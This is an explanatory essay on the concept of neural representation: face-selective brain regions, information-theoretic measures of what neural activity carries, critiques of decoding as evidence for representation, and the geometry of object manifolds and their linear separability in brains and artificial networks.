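# Whether patterns of neural activity represent things, and what follows for reading features out of artificial networks

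## What is claimed when neurons are said to represent a face

In neuroscience, a neural representation is a pattern of brain activity that stands for something, most often something outside the brain, such as a face, a place or the direction in which an object is moving. Machine-learning researchers also use "representation" for the patterns of numbers that arise inside an artificial neural network while it processes an image or a sentence. Both fields rely heavily on the idea, but neither has a definition that everyone accepts. In *Defining Neural "Representation"*, Perkins quotes the neuroscientist Konrad Kording as saying that the word "might mean something very different from one professor to another".

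Faces are a convenient test case. Monkeys and humans both have patches of visual cortex that respond far more strongly to faces than to other objects, and researchers have recorded from these patches, imaged them, stimulated them and studied people with damage to them.

### Activity as a point in a space

A neuron sends signals as brief electrical pulses, or spikes. Its firing rate is the number of spikes per second, which experimenters usually estimate by counting spikes in a short window after a picture appears. To take invented numbers, a neuron in a face-selective region might fire 5 spikes per second in response to a blank screen, 60 to a face and 20 to a round clock.

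That neuron alone would be a poor guide to what the animal is looking at, since a dimly lit face might also bring it to 20. Hence the interest in many neurons at once. Take *n* neurons and write their rates at one moment as a list, **r** = (r₁, r₂, …, rₙ). This list is the population state. It is also a point in a space with one axis per neuron: three neurons firing at 60, 5 and 22 spikes per second put the state at (60, 5, 22). With a thousand neurons nobody can draw the space, but distance and direction work in it as they do in three dimensions. So it makes sense to ask whether the points for faces lie near one another, or whether a flat boundary separates them from the points for everything else. The dim face and the clock, which look the same on one axis, may lie far apart once the other axes come in. (The same picture never produces exactly the same spike counts twice, so strictly each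 picture evokes a small cloud of points.)

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a common method in humans, tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue, each containing a great many neurons, and does not record spikes. Researchers treat the list of block values as a vector too, but it is coarse and may not capture information in the fine pattern of spikes.

Visual signals start at the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. They pass through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex (V1), at the back of the head, where many neurons respond to an edge of a particular orientation in one small part of the visual field. V1 projects to V2 and V2 to V4, where neurons respond to more elaborate patterns, such as textures and curved contours, over larger parts of the field. V4 projects to inferior temporal cortex (IT), along the lower side of the temporal lobe.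 Many IT neurons respond to whole objects or large parts of them, and the face-selective regions of the monkey brain lie mostly here. The best-known human counterpart of these regions is the fusiform face area (FFA), on the underside of the brain. Most of the areas along this route also send connections back to earlier ones, and some connections skip a stage.

### The same description for an artificial network

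An artificial network has units in place of neurons and layers in place of areas. Each unit multiplies every number it receives from the layer before by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total (a common one turns negative totals into zero). The result is the unit's activation. For a whole layer the step is

**h**′ = f(W**h** + **b**)

where **h** is the list of activations in one layer, **h**′ the list in the next, W the table of weights, **b** the constants and f the nonlinear function. Training sets W and **b**. After training they usually stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Weights thus play roughly the part that the strengths of connections between neurons play in a brain, and activations the part of firing rates.

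A hidden layer is any layer between input and output. Its population state is its activation pattern, again a point in a space with one axis per unit. A network trained to match names to photographs turns a grid of pixel values into one such point at each hidden layer. Artificial networks are much easier to study than brains, because software can read every unit exactly and overwrite any of them, while electrodes reach only a small sample of neurons.

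### What "this region represents faces" can mean

If a laboratory records from a face-selective region of IT and reports that the region represents faces, most listeners will agree, but they may be agreeing to different claims. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish these claims in *Use and usability*. The seven authors, who include Andrew Richmond, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Rosa Cao, come from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, and they admit that they may not share a single concept of representation. They list four properties that an internal state of a brain or network may have.

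The state may carry information, meaning only that it depends statistically on some feature of the world. A feature is any property that can vary, such as whether a face is present, whose face it is, or how the light falls on it. Mutual information is a standard measure of this dependence.

The information may be useful, meaning that it bears on the system's goals. The texture of a maze's walls matters a good deal to a rat looking for somewhere to climb out, but not to one looking for the way to food. Neural activity alone is therefore not enough to determine whether information is useful, because that also depends on the task and on how the researcher describes it.

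The information may be in a usable format, meaning that later stages can extract it with the operations they have. Those operations are usually modeled as a linear readout, which is a weighted sum of the population state, with a threshold if the answer is yes or no. The readout with a threshold corresponds to the flat boundary in the geometrical picture. Useful information can be in an unusable format, and the retina is the classic example. Its output contains information about who is standing in front of the animal, but no simple weighted sum of retinal signals identifies that person as position and lighting change. Conversely, a rat's brain might hold wall texture in a form that a linear readout extracts easily, even though the rat has no need of it.

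Finally, later stages may use the state, meaning that it causes a difference downstream, in memory or behaviour. For example, when an observer judges the overall direction of a field of moving dots, parts of the nervous system carry information about the directions of single dots and small clusters. All of this information is potentially relevant, but perhaps only some of the activity contributes to the judgement.

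Out of these properties Baker and colleagues build three notions of representation, and the laboratory's sentence changes its meaning with each of them.

If representing something only means carrying information about it, a brain region represents faces if its activity depends on whether a face is present. This is a very weak requirement. The retina meets it, and by the same standard a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Machine-learning researchers often use "represent" in this sense, in which any hidden layer whose activations vary with the input represents the input.

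If representing something means carrying usable information about it, the information must also be relevant to a goal, in a format that a later stage could use, or both. A typical claim of this kind is that a linear classifier can tell faces from other things using fMRI signals from the FFA, while the identity of the face is easier to extract further forward in the temporal lobe. An experimenter can test this by building the classifier and seeing whether it works, but a working classifier doesn't show whether anything in the brain does the same thing.

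In the sense of "represents" used here, the region represents faces only if its activity affects how the animal perceives or treats faces. The paper therefore cites causal evidence for the FFA. Electrical stimulation there produces face-like percepts, and damage there impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities.

Baker and colleagues resist ranking these notions with use at the top, and their cases support them. Activity in a frog's brain demonstrably helps drive its strikes at prey, so it counts as used, although researchers still dispute its format and whether it concerns food or just small moving things. In a mouse, place cells (neurons that fire when the animal is at a particular location) can, on one interpretation, run through a path that the mouse has never taken. That activity is potentially useful for a later task, but it does not track the present state of the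 world.

Many philosophers also require that a representation can be wrong. A map can misrepresent a city by showing the station on the wrong side of the river, but smoke cannot misrepresent the fire it indicates. Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, include this condition in their criteria. Neural activity that represents something should correlate with it and affect behaviour, the behaviour should fail without that activity, and the activity should have a purpose that determines which cases are misrepresentations.

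Statistical dependence alone doesn't explain how neural activity could be in error. People often see a face in the front of an electrical outlet. Suppose the FFA responded to outlets exactly as it does to faces. Its activity would then carry information about the category "faces or outlets" and would never be in error. The response to an outlet is a mistake only if the activity has a function, such as picking out other people. How neural activity could acquire a function is a central question for philosophical theories of content.

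Whether a pattern represents a face is also a different question from whether the person experiences anything. People with blindsight deny seeing things in part of their visual field, but can still act on visual information from it.

### How sure researchers are about the word

*Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion* (Vilarroya, 2017) reports a 2016 email survey that asked 266 researchers, who worked either on place cells or on patterns in fMRI data, for their intuitive definition of representation. The 102 who replied gave about as many definitions. Nearly all the definitions linked some neural activity to something in the environment, so the paper gives a minimal definition of a representation as a pattern of neural activity that stands for an environmental feature in the brain's internal workings. This definition depends on the meaning of "stands for", which respondents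 explained variously as pointing, carrying information, encoding or mirroring.

In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) approached the question less directly, by describing experiments and asking whether the word "represents" applied. They sent 14,338 recruitment emails, many of which university servers blocked, and also advertised on blogs and mailing lists. Of the 736 people who finished the survey, they analyzed responses from 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. Participants read short accounts of fictional studies in which part of the brain responded to pictures of faces. They then rated six descriptions of that response from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree): that it represents the stimulus, is about it, identifies it, responds to it, processes it, or carries information about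 it.

The neuroscientists and psychologists readily accepted "responds to", "processes" and "carries information". For "represents", their average answer was "neither agree nor disagree". Individual answers also clustered around the middle, so the average was not the result of strong agreement and strong disagreement averaging out. Yet towards the end of the same survey, a very large majority answered yes to "Does cognition involve representations?"

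Each of the four studies also probed one condition that might matter to the word.

| Condition | What respondents read | Effect on "represents" |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A single neuron responded, or a whole area | Very little |
| Specificity | The area responded to faces only, or to houses too | Psychologists agreed more when it responded to faces only; no significant effect among neuroscientists |
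| Function | The area's activity merely correlated with faces, or also had a role in a wider network | None found |
| Error | An area that responds to faces responded once to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists tended to reject "misrepresents"; philosophers were less unwilling to use it |

Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation is unclear, because its users have few commitments about what must be true of a representation, and confused, because it does not separate representations from natural signs such as smoke. The charge of confusion is less secure, because a scientist may simply want to know much more about what a brain area does before describing its activity as mistaken. When a reader raised this possibility, the reply in the comments on Favela and Machery (2024), *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation"*, conceded that the data could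 not rule it out.

The finding of uncertainty is harder to explain away, though it may show less than it seems to. Most of the accounts described only a correlation between faces and activity, and anyone who reserves "represents" for activity that the brain uses should hesitate over that. The study on function counts against this reading, because stating a role in a wider network made no difference. But a sentence and two figures about a network are weaker evidence of use than an experiment in which silencing the area changes what the animal does. Researchers also seem able to say which notion they hold when the notions are presented separately. At a 2024 conference, Baker and colleagues explained their scheme to visitors at their poster and asked which notion they think with and which they publish with. The answers varied, and some visitors reported thinking in terms of use while publishing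 only on usability; nobody reported the reverse. The poll was small and informal, so it is weak evidence.

Richmond (2023), in a commentary on *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, accepts the result but rejects the inference that the concept should be reformed or eliminated. Sorting things into kinds is only one use of a scientific concept. Engineers model traffic with the mathematics of fluids, and a survey that asked them whether traffic is a fluid would miss how the concept is useful to them. He adds that scientists may become cautious when philosophers ask, because they know that philosophers are particular about the word "representation".

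Favela and Machery have since become more interested in the possibility that the vagueness is useful. In a discussion hosted by Middlebrooks (2025), *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*, Favela compared the word with "gene", whose looseness may let different kinds of biologists talk to one another, though he would still prefer to drop "representation" altogether. The neuroscientist John Krakauer objects in *Where did real representations go?* that this is a sad fate for so deep a concept. Cao was more lenient in the discussion. She would let neuroscientists keep the word for states that have little to do with mental representation, and she said the harm comes from switching from one sense to the other and then claiming to have an explanation. This switch is easy to make with faces. An experimenter shows that a classifier can detect faces from a region's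 activity, and readers come away believing that the animal uses that region to recognise faces.

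## Carrying information about a feature

When a classifier detects faces from a brain region's activity, that activity must depend on whether a face is present. Information theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948 to help engineers design communication systems, measures how strong such a dependence is, whatever its form.

### Uncertainty in bits

The theory starts from uncertainty. If a variable x takes the values x₁, x₂, … with probabilities p(x₁), p(x₂), …, its entropy in bits is

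H(x) = −Σ p(xᵢ) log₂ p(xᵢ)

If half the pictures in an experiment show a face, the variable "face present" has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a coin toss. If only one picture in ten shows a face, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "no face" will usually be right. A variable that never changes has an entropy of 0.

The conditional entropy H(x|y) is the average uncertainty about x that remains for someone who knows y. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing y reduces the uncertainty:

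I(x;y) = H(x) − H(x|y)

Suppose a brain region is active for 90% of face pictures and 10% of other pictures, and the two kinds are equally common. Someone who guesses "face" whenever the region is active will be wrong one time in ten. Knowing whether the region is active reduces the uncertainty about whether a picture shows a face from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits, so the region carries about 0.53 bits of information about the presence of a face. This quantity, called mutual information, is symmetric, so the presence of a face also carries about 0.53 bits about the region's activity. Nobody thinks that faces represent brain regions, so representation must require more than mutual information.

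Mutual information also has a conditional form. I(x;y|z) is the amount that y adds about x for someone who already knows z.

### Sensitivity, specificity and invariance

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, use these quantities to sort the evidence that neuroscientists offer when they claim that a response represents something. They write s for the feature of interest, n for any other features, and r for the neural response, which is usually a population state. Three of their four measures concern the relation between r and the world:

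Sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)

Specificity = I(s;r) / H(r)

Invariance = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s)

All three run from 0 to 1. (The fourth, functionality, is the causal question of whether the brain uses r.) In medical testing, the first two names refer to rates of correct positive and negative results, but here they refer to different quantities.

Sensitivity is the share of the uncertainty about s that r removes. When it is 1, an observer could infer s from r without error. Specificity is the share of the variability in r that s explains. The two can differ widely. Suppose a neuron fires for one person's face and for none of 99 others, all equally common. Its specificity to identity is 1, because identity fully determines whether it fires. Its sensitivity is only about 0.01, because on most trials it is silent, which rules out only one person in a hundred. Real responses rarely reach 1 on either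 measure. Arousal, wandering attention and neural noise all change r when s stays the same, and people can have inaccurate representations, as when someone who knows little about trees mistakes many other species for beeches. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022), an earlier statement of the same criteria, treats them as matters of degree.

Invariance concerns how little the response r depends on nuisance features, such as brightness. If the face pictures in an experiment happen to be brighter than the others, a response that depends only on faces will also correlate with brightness. The formula therefore holds s fixed, measuring how much of the variation in r is explained by brightness within the face pictures and within the other pictures.

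Every one of these values depends on which features the researcher includes. In an example from Pohl and colleagues, a participant looks at apples and decides whether to eat them, while researchers look for a response that represents ripeness. The apples are of a kind in which the red ones tend to be ripe and the green ones unripe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the apples are red, that 90% of the red ones and 10% of the green ones are ripe, and that r copies the colour exactly. The sensitivity of r to ripeness is then 0.53, which is high enough that the researchers could wrongly conclude that r represents ripeness. They can find the mistake by including colour as n. Among apples of one colour, r never changes, so it carries no information about ripeness. Among equally ripe apples, r still follows the colour, so its invariance to colour is 0. Of these two features, the response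 is about colour. A better experiment would use apples that can be green when ripe. If every red apple were ripe and every green one unripe, no analysis of the data could separate the two features.

Gessell, Geib and De Brigard, in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, doubt that better experiments can ever fully solve the problem. In their thought experiment, a neuroscientist trains a classifier to distinguish the brain activity for pictures of living and non-living things. By coincidence, all the living things are small and all the non-living things are large. A second neuroscientist finds the data without the labels, sorts the pictures by size, and trains an equally good classifier on those categories. A third could separate the two features by adding large animals and small tools, but some other feature might still vary with the labels. Real studies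 have raised a similar problem. In 2001 Haxby and colleagues reported distinct patterns in the underside of the brain for bottles, chairs, faces and other categories. In 2012 Konkle and Oliva found that activity there also depends on whether an object is larger or smaller than a person, so a pattern for bottles might be a pattern for small things.

The objection is correct in principle, but it applies to any experiment that varies one thing to study another. Scientists usually accept this limitation and rule out the likely alternatives, which for faces would include roundness, symmetry and being alive. In practice, the objection means that a sensitivity of 0.53 describes a region and a set of pictures together. Changing the set can change the value even if the neurons behave exactly as before, because H(s) and H(r) both depend on how often each picture appears.

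### Two areas with the same information

A small artificial example shows what the measures can and cannot distinguish. Let s be 1 if a face is present and 0 if not, and let n be 1 if the light is bright and 0 if it is dim. Both are independent fair coin tosses. An early area has two units, a and b. Unit a computes "s XOR n", which is 1 when exactly one of s and n is 1, and unit b copies n. A late area has two units. One copies s, and the other, e, is pure noise (another coin toss).

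| Face (s) | Bright light (n) | Early area (a, b) | Late area (s, e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) or (0, 1) |
| 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) or (0, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) or (1, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) or (1, 1) |

Neither early unit on its own carries any information about faces. Unit a is on for half of the face pictures and half of the others, and b's activity doesn't depend on whether the picture shows a face. A supplement to the 2024 preprint of *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* analyses a unit like a by itself. The unit's sensitivity to both s and n is 0, but someone who knows n can determine s with certainty from the unit's activity. According to the supplement, such a unit represents the combination, s XOR n, and neither feature separately.

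There is a face exactly when the two early units, a and b, differ. An experimenter who tested one unit at a time would miss this.

The early area as a whole has four equally likely states, so H(r) = 2 bits. The state determines s, so I(s;r) = 1 bit, which gives a sensitivity of 1/1 = 1 and a specificity of 1/2. With s fixed, two states remain possible, so H(r|s) = 1 bit. The light determines which one occurs, so I(n;r|s) = 1 bit and invariance is 1 − 1/1 = 0.

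In the late area H(r) is again 2 bits and I(s;r) again 1 bit, so sensitivity is 1 and specificity 1/2, exactly as before. With s fixed there is still 1 bit of variability, but now it all comes from the noise unit, and the light explains none of it. Invariance is 1 − 0/1 = 1. (Without the noise unit H(r|s) would be 0, and the formula would divide zero by zero. The supplement counts a case of that kind as perfect invariance.)

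So of these measures, only invariance distinguishes the two areas. But it does not measure how conveniently an area presents its information. Consider a third area in which one unit copies s and the other copies n. Anyone who wants to know about faces need only look at the first unit, but the area as a whole has a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 1/2 and an invariance of 0, the same as the early area. The values match because each state of the early area corresponds to exactly one state of the third area, and a reversible recoding never changes mutual information.

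Pohl and colleagues get around this by applying the measures to some aspect of the response, f(r), instead of the whole response. If f picks out the first unit of the third area, its invariance is 1. But "whether a and b differ" is also an aspect of the early area's state, and its invariance is 1 too. The measures therefore need a limit on which aspects count, and the supplement bases that limit on what later parts of the brain actually use. Another common limit is to count only sufficiently simple aspects, which would exclude the early area because thresholding a weighted sum of a and b cannot recover s.

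### The retina carries at least as much

The late area in the example could compute its first unit from a and b, but it could not have learned anything about faces that the early area lacked. This is an instance of a general theorem, the data processing inequality. If z depends on x only through y, then

I(x;z) ≤ I(x;y)

The information that y and z jointly carry about x can be split up in either order, so I(x;y) + I(x;z|y) = I(x;z) + I(x;y|z). Since z depends on x only through y, it adds no information about x once y is known, and I(x;z|y) = 0. Therefore I(x;y) = I(x;z) + I(x;y|z). The last term cannot be negative, so I(x;z) ≤ I(x;y).

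Now let x be the presence of a face, y the activity of the retina and z the activity of a face-selective region later in the visual pathway. If the region receives information about the scene only through the eyes, it cannot carry more information about faces than the retina does, provided that y includes the recent history of retinal activity, since the brain has memory. Sensitivity can therefore only fall or stay level from one stage to the next. If carrying information about faces is enough to represent them, the retina represents faces at least as well as any region that neuroscientists call face-selective.

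Few neuroscientists describe the retina that way. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) quotes the vision researcher David Cox, who states the usual view that "the problem of vision is not one of information content, but of format". Later stages discard some information and rearrange the rest. Pohl and colleagues point out that specificity and invariance for complex features tend to rise along the pathway even though sensitivity cannot. In the example, the early area carries one bit about the face and one about the light, and the late area keeps only the bit about the face.

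This partly explains why the face-selective region seems a better candidate than the retina. The explanation is incomplete because the third area, which has separate units for face and light, is no more invariant than the early one.

### The decoder's dictum

Researchers seldom calculate mutual information directly, because that requires the full probability distribution of r, and with hundreds of neurons there are never enough trials to estimate it. Instead they train a decoder, whose performance on new data gives a lower bound on sensitivity. The decoder assigns a probability to each possible value of s, and its loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value. This loss is at least H(s|r), and equals it only if the decoder's probabilities are exactly right. A decoder that beats chance therefore shows that the sensitivity is above 0. Failing to beat chance doesn't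 show that the sensitivity is 0, because a different decoder might succeed.

Many researchers go further and treat the fact that information can be decoded from patterns of neural activity as strong evidence about what those patterns represent. Ritchie and colleagues call this the decoder's dictum, and they reconstruct the argument for it because researchers rarely make it openly.

1. If a classifier can distinguish the activity patterns for two conditions, the patterns contain information about the conditions.
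2. If patterns of activity represent something, there must be some way to decode it from them, since the brain has to read its own code.
3. A representation is a state that carries information about its usual causes, in a format that lets the state function as a carrier of that information.
4. A linear classifier is a reasonable approximation to the way the brain reads its own signals, because a single neuron can compute something like a weighted sum.
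5. So if a linear classifier succeeds, the information is probably in a format the brain can use, and the patterns probably represent it.

The second premise is that represented features can be decoded, but the argument has to infer representation from decodability, so it depends mostly on the fourth premise. Everyone in the debate agrees that the argument would fail for very flexible non-linear classifiers, because a powerful enough one could extract almost any feature from almost any visual region, and could presumably find faces in the retina. Linear classifiers are supposed to avoid this problem because they can do so much less.

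Ritchie and colleagues reply that a linear classifier can be biologically plausible and still be greedy, meaning that it will use any weighted sum of the measured signals that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain uses anything similar. Their main example is the orientation of striped patterns, which classifiers can decode from fMRI signals in V1. V1 does represent orientation, in columns of neurons that prefer similar angles. But fMRI measures blocks of tissue too large to resolve the columns, and it is still unclear what the classifiers rely on. Each block may happen to contain slightly more columns of one kind than another, there may be larger biases across the map of the visual field, or the edges of the stimulus may affect the signal. So even when the dictum leads to the right conclusion, the classifier may be relying on something other than the brain's representation.

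Decoding accuracy can point to the wrong brain area as the one specialized for motion. Most neurons in V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, while fewer than half of those in V1 do. Yet when Seymour and colleagues decoded motion from fMRI signals in 2009, their classifier was right 86% of the time in V1 and only 65% in V5/MT+. A later study traced the difference to a response bias that is present in the early visual areas but not in V5/MT+.

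Failure to decode a feature is also unreliable evidence that the neurons carry no information about it. Dubois and colleagues compared fMRI decoding with recordings from single neurons in the face-selective patches of the macaque brain. In the patches nearest the front, the fMRI classifier could not identify individual faces, although the recordings showed that the neurons there carry plenty of information about identity.

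These cases make a strong argument against the dictum for fMRI, where a classifier can exploit quirks of blood flow and how the scanner divides up the tissue. They are weaker against it for recordings of spikes, where the classifier's inputs are signals that other neurons might receive. The classifier can still be too greedy, because it may use a weighted sum that a neuron could compute but none does. Even so, decoding from spikes is at least evidence about usable information, which is more than Ritchie and colleagues grant decoding in general.

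They want to keep decoding but add a psychological model that predicts behaviour from the structure of the activity. Behaviour depends on how the brain reads its own signals, whereas a classifier's success does not. Showing that decoding accuracy rises and falls with performance isn't enough, because badly formatted information in an early area may correlate with behaviour too. Psychologists have long described stimuli as points in a space, with similar stimuli close together, and used the distances between them to predict choices and reaction times. If the same model works when the distances come from neural activity, then it has tested the format of the activity as well as the information it carries.

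Sha and colleagues compared similarity judgements for pictures of animals and objects with the similarities between patterns of brain activity. Where the two agreed, a single dimension running from less to more animate explained the neural patterns best. Carlson and Ritchie found that people categorised a picture faster when its activity pattern lay further from a classifier's boundary, as expected if patterns near the boundary make decisions harder.

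The repair also works on the two-unit example. In the early area, a face in dim light, (1, 0), is further from a face in bright light, (0, 1), than from either of the states without a face. That arrangement doesn't match the judgments of an observer who finds the two faces alike in any light. In the late area, once the noise averages out, all faces fall on one point and everything else on another. Still, the evidence is correlational, and two areas could have the same geometry when only one drives behaviour. Ritchie and colleagues claim only that such studies show where research should go next.

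### When information is enough

All of this assumes that claims about representation should be about what the brain reads. Baker and colleagues reply that for some projects they need not be. Researchers who call any information-carrying state a representation can study how such states differ without first settling which of them count as representations. In machine learning, for example, one influential ideal is a representation that keeps all the information relevant to a task and nothing else. By that standard, the retina's representation of faces is complete but includes a huge amount of irrelevant information, and the late area's would be perfect for detecting faces if it dropped its noise unit. This comparison requires calling the retina's activity a representation.

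Experimenters, too, often want to know only where information is present. In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) argue that decoding is a good tool for this but a weak one for discovering how a region works. Their example is a classifier that distinguishes one photograph of a cat from one of a dog. It should succeed with activity from the retina, V1 or a high-level area, since the two images differ at every stage. Adding more photographs doesn't help if the classifier is tested on the same ones it was trained on. Only a classifier that succeeds with new cats and dogs gives evidence that the region separates the categories. *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018) similarly argues that decoding shows that information is present, but that any claim about mental content needs further evidence of how that information affects other regions and behaviour.

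When people first put on prism glasses that swap left and right, they reach to the wrong side, even though their brains carry exactly as much information about location as before. The modest notion cannot account for this error or for the mistaken response to an electrical outlet.

Decoding results are also hard to interpret. Gessell and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on neural activity to distinguish cats from dogs. Both animals are alive, furry and kept as pets, so the classifier ignores these features and relies on differences, such as dogs being friendly and cats aloof. Given the activity for a teddy bear, it outputs "dog" with high confidence, but given the activity for a rabbit, which is much more like both animals, it has no basis for choosing either label. The experimenter has found information about the difference between dogs and cats, which is less than information about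 dogs. Similarly, a classifier trained to distinguish faces from houses will output one of those two labels even when the animal is looking at a clock.

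## Information that a simple downstream stage can read

If the retina carries at least as much information about faces as any later stage, the later stages must be useful because they put that information in a better format. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, argue that successive stages rearrange their input until a weighted sum of the activity is enough to identify the object. They then call the information explicit.

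The brain can't learn just one retinal pattern per object, because position, distance, viewing angle, lighting and background all change the pattern, and faces also change shape when people talk or smile. The visual system has to recognize all these patterns as the same object without confusing them with patterns from anything else. It does this fast enough that monkeys can respond to an object's category as little as 250 milliseconds after a picture appears, and people after about 350.

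### Object manifolds

DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, describe the problem geometrically. One glimpse of a face is one point in the space of retinal activity, which has about a million axes, one for each cell that carries the retina's output. If the face turns slightly, the point moves slightly. As the face's pose, position, size and lighting vary, the points it could produce form a continuous curved surface called the object manifold. This surface has few dimensions (two, if the face only turns left and right and tips up and down), although it bends through a space with about a million.

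Two manifolds are linearly separable if a hyperplane, the flat boundary of a linear readout, can separate all of one from all of the other. A single neuron that sums its inputs and fires above a threshold could therefore tell apart two objects whose manifolds are linearly separable, in any view.

If no hyperplane separates the manifolds even though they never touch, they are tangled. DiCarlo and Cox compare them to two sheets of paper crumpled together. The crumpling doesn't change the mutual information, because each point still belongs to only one object. To show that the difficulty is real, DiCarlo and Cox generated 120-by-120-pixel images of two modelled faces, with mild changes in pose, position, size and lighting. The two manifolds were badly tangled in the resulting 14,400-dimensional space. Untangling means flattening such manifolds and moving them apart over successive stages.

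A hyperplane accepts everything on one side as "Joe", including points very far from Joe's manifold. DiCarlo and Cox argue that this doesn't make it too crude for recognition, because the neurons can't reach most of those points. Firing rates have a minimum and a maximum, and neurons that share inputs cannot vary independently.

### Adding a third unit

In the two-unit example, the early area is tangled because a face is present exactly when a and b differ. Suppose a linear readout reports a face whenever w₁a + w₂b is greater than a threshold t. It must satisfy four inequalities to be right every time.

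| Scene | State (a, b) | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| No face, dim light | (0, 0) | 0 ≤ t |
| No face, bright light | (1, 1) | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |
| Face, dim light | (1, 0) | w₁ > t |
| Face, bright light | (0, 1) | w₂ > t |

Adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. The second requires w₁ + w₂ ≤ t, so 2t < t, which means that t is negative. But the first requires t to be at least 0, so no choice of weights and threshold works. (A readout that reports a face when the sum is low fares no better, because reversing all the signs turns it into one of the readouts above.)

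A linear readout can still be right in three of the four cases. If it outputs "face" whenever a + b exceeds ½, it is wrong only for the empty scene in bright light. Its accuracy is 75%, compared with 50% for guessing, even though the code is not linearly separable. Above-chance accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence than separability.

Now add a third unit, c = a AND b, which is on only when a and b are both on. One simple neuron could compute this by adding a and b and firing if the total exceeds 1.5. With c available,

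s = a + b − 2c

The empty scenes have states (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), which give 0 and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The faces have states (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which both give 1, so a weighted sum now recovers s exactly.

The four states of a and b are the corners of a square, with the two faces on one diagonal and the two empty scenes on the other. Because the diagonals cross, no straight line can separate the faces from the empty scenes. The third unit adds a dimension and raises the corner (1, 1) along it, so one diagonal passes above the other and a plane fits between them.

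The new population carries no more information than the old one, because a and b already determine c. Its sensitivity, specificity and invariance are unchanged, and its invariance to light is still 0. So a population can make a feature easy to read while its activity as a whole depends on a nuisance feature.

The reverse is also possible. If a coin toss inside the brain, e, replaces the light in the original early area, the units compute s XOR e and e. The light then makes no difference and invariance is 1, but the four inequalities still apply, so no linear readout can find the face.

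Many IT neurons tolerate some change in an object's position, size or lighting. DiCarlo and Cox argue that a population can support recognition without full invariance in each neuron, so such invariance is not the goal. In the three-unit population, every unit changes with the light in at least some scenes.

### What extra dimensions add

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how often a hyperplane can do this kind of job. Take P points in a space with N axes and label each one "yes" or "no". There are 2ᴾ ways of doing so. Suppose the points are in general position, which in two dimensions means that no three lie on one line, and in three dimensions that no four lie on one plane. Then the number of labellings that a weighted sum with a threshold can reproduce is

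2 × [C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N)]

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m.

For the corners of the square, P = 4 and N = 2, which gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The two that fail are the labelling by faces and its reverse. With a third axis the total becomes 2 × (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 16, so a hyperplane can reproduce every labelling. In large populations, the fraction of labellings a hyperplane can reproduce drops abruptly from nearly all to almost none as P rises past 2N.

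Extra units help only if they compute something nonlinear. If the third unit had computed a + b, the four states would still have lain on a flat sheet and the readout would have gained nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. Li and Wang (2023), in *Toward a computational theory of manifold untangling*, ask whether dimensionality or nonlinearity matters more and favour dimensionality, but their examples need both. Adding a third axis for distance from the centre makes points on two concentric circles separable, and that distance is a nonlinear function of the original two coordinates. In their version of the XOR problem, the third coordinate is the XOR itself, which is the answer the readout needs.

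Being able to separate arbitrary labellings also differs from recognising objects. If a population allowed every labelling, a readout could group half the views of Joe with half the views of Sam as easily as it could group all the views of Joe. Cover's count also treats each state as an exact point, but the noisy responses to different pictures may overlap.

### How many objects a population can separate

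Recognition requires a stricter version of the question, in which all views of an object must receive the same label. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024) describes a theory that answers it. Suppose there are N neurons and P object manifolds, and each whole manifold is randomly assigned to one of two classes. When N and P are large, a hyperplane can almost certainly separate the classes if P is below α_c × N, and almost certainly cannot if P is above it. The critical ratio α_c, called the manifold capacity, is therefore roughly the maximum number of separable objects per neuron. For manifolds that have shrunk to single points, the capacity is 2, by Cover's result.

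Real manifolds are larger, and their size and shape reduce the capacity. For manifolds that extend in many directions, the theory gives the approximation

α_c ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D

R is a manifold's radius relative to the typical distance between manifold centres, and D is the number of directions in which the manifold extends. Both are measured on the points that constrain the separating hyperplane, so they depend on how the manifolds are arranged as well as on their individual shapes.

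To take invented numbers, if D = 20 and R = 1, capacity is 0.1, and 1,000 neurons could separate about 100 objects. Halving the radius raises the number to 250. Halving the dimension instead raises it to 200. The formula assumes that the positions and orientations of different manifolds are unrelated. The manifolds of real images violate this assumption, especially at early stages, so researchers remove the correlations between the centres before applying it. (In artificial networks trained to classify photographs, capacity rises from layer to layer as the manifolds shrink and lose dimensions.)

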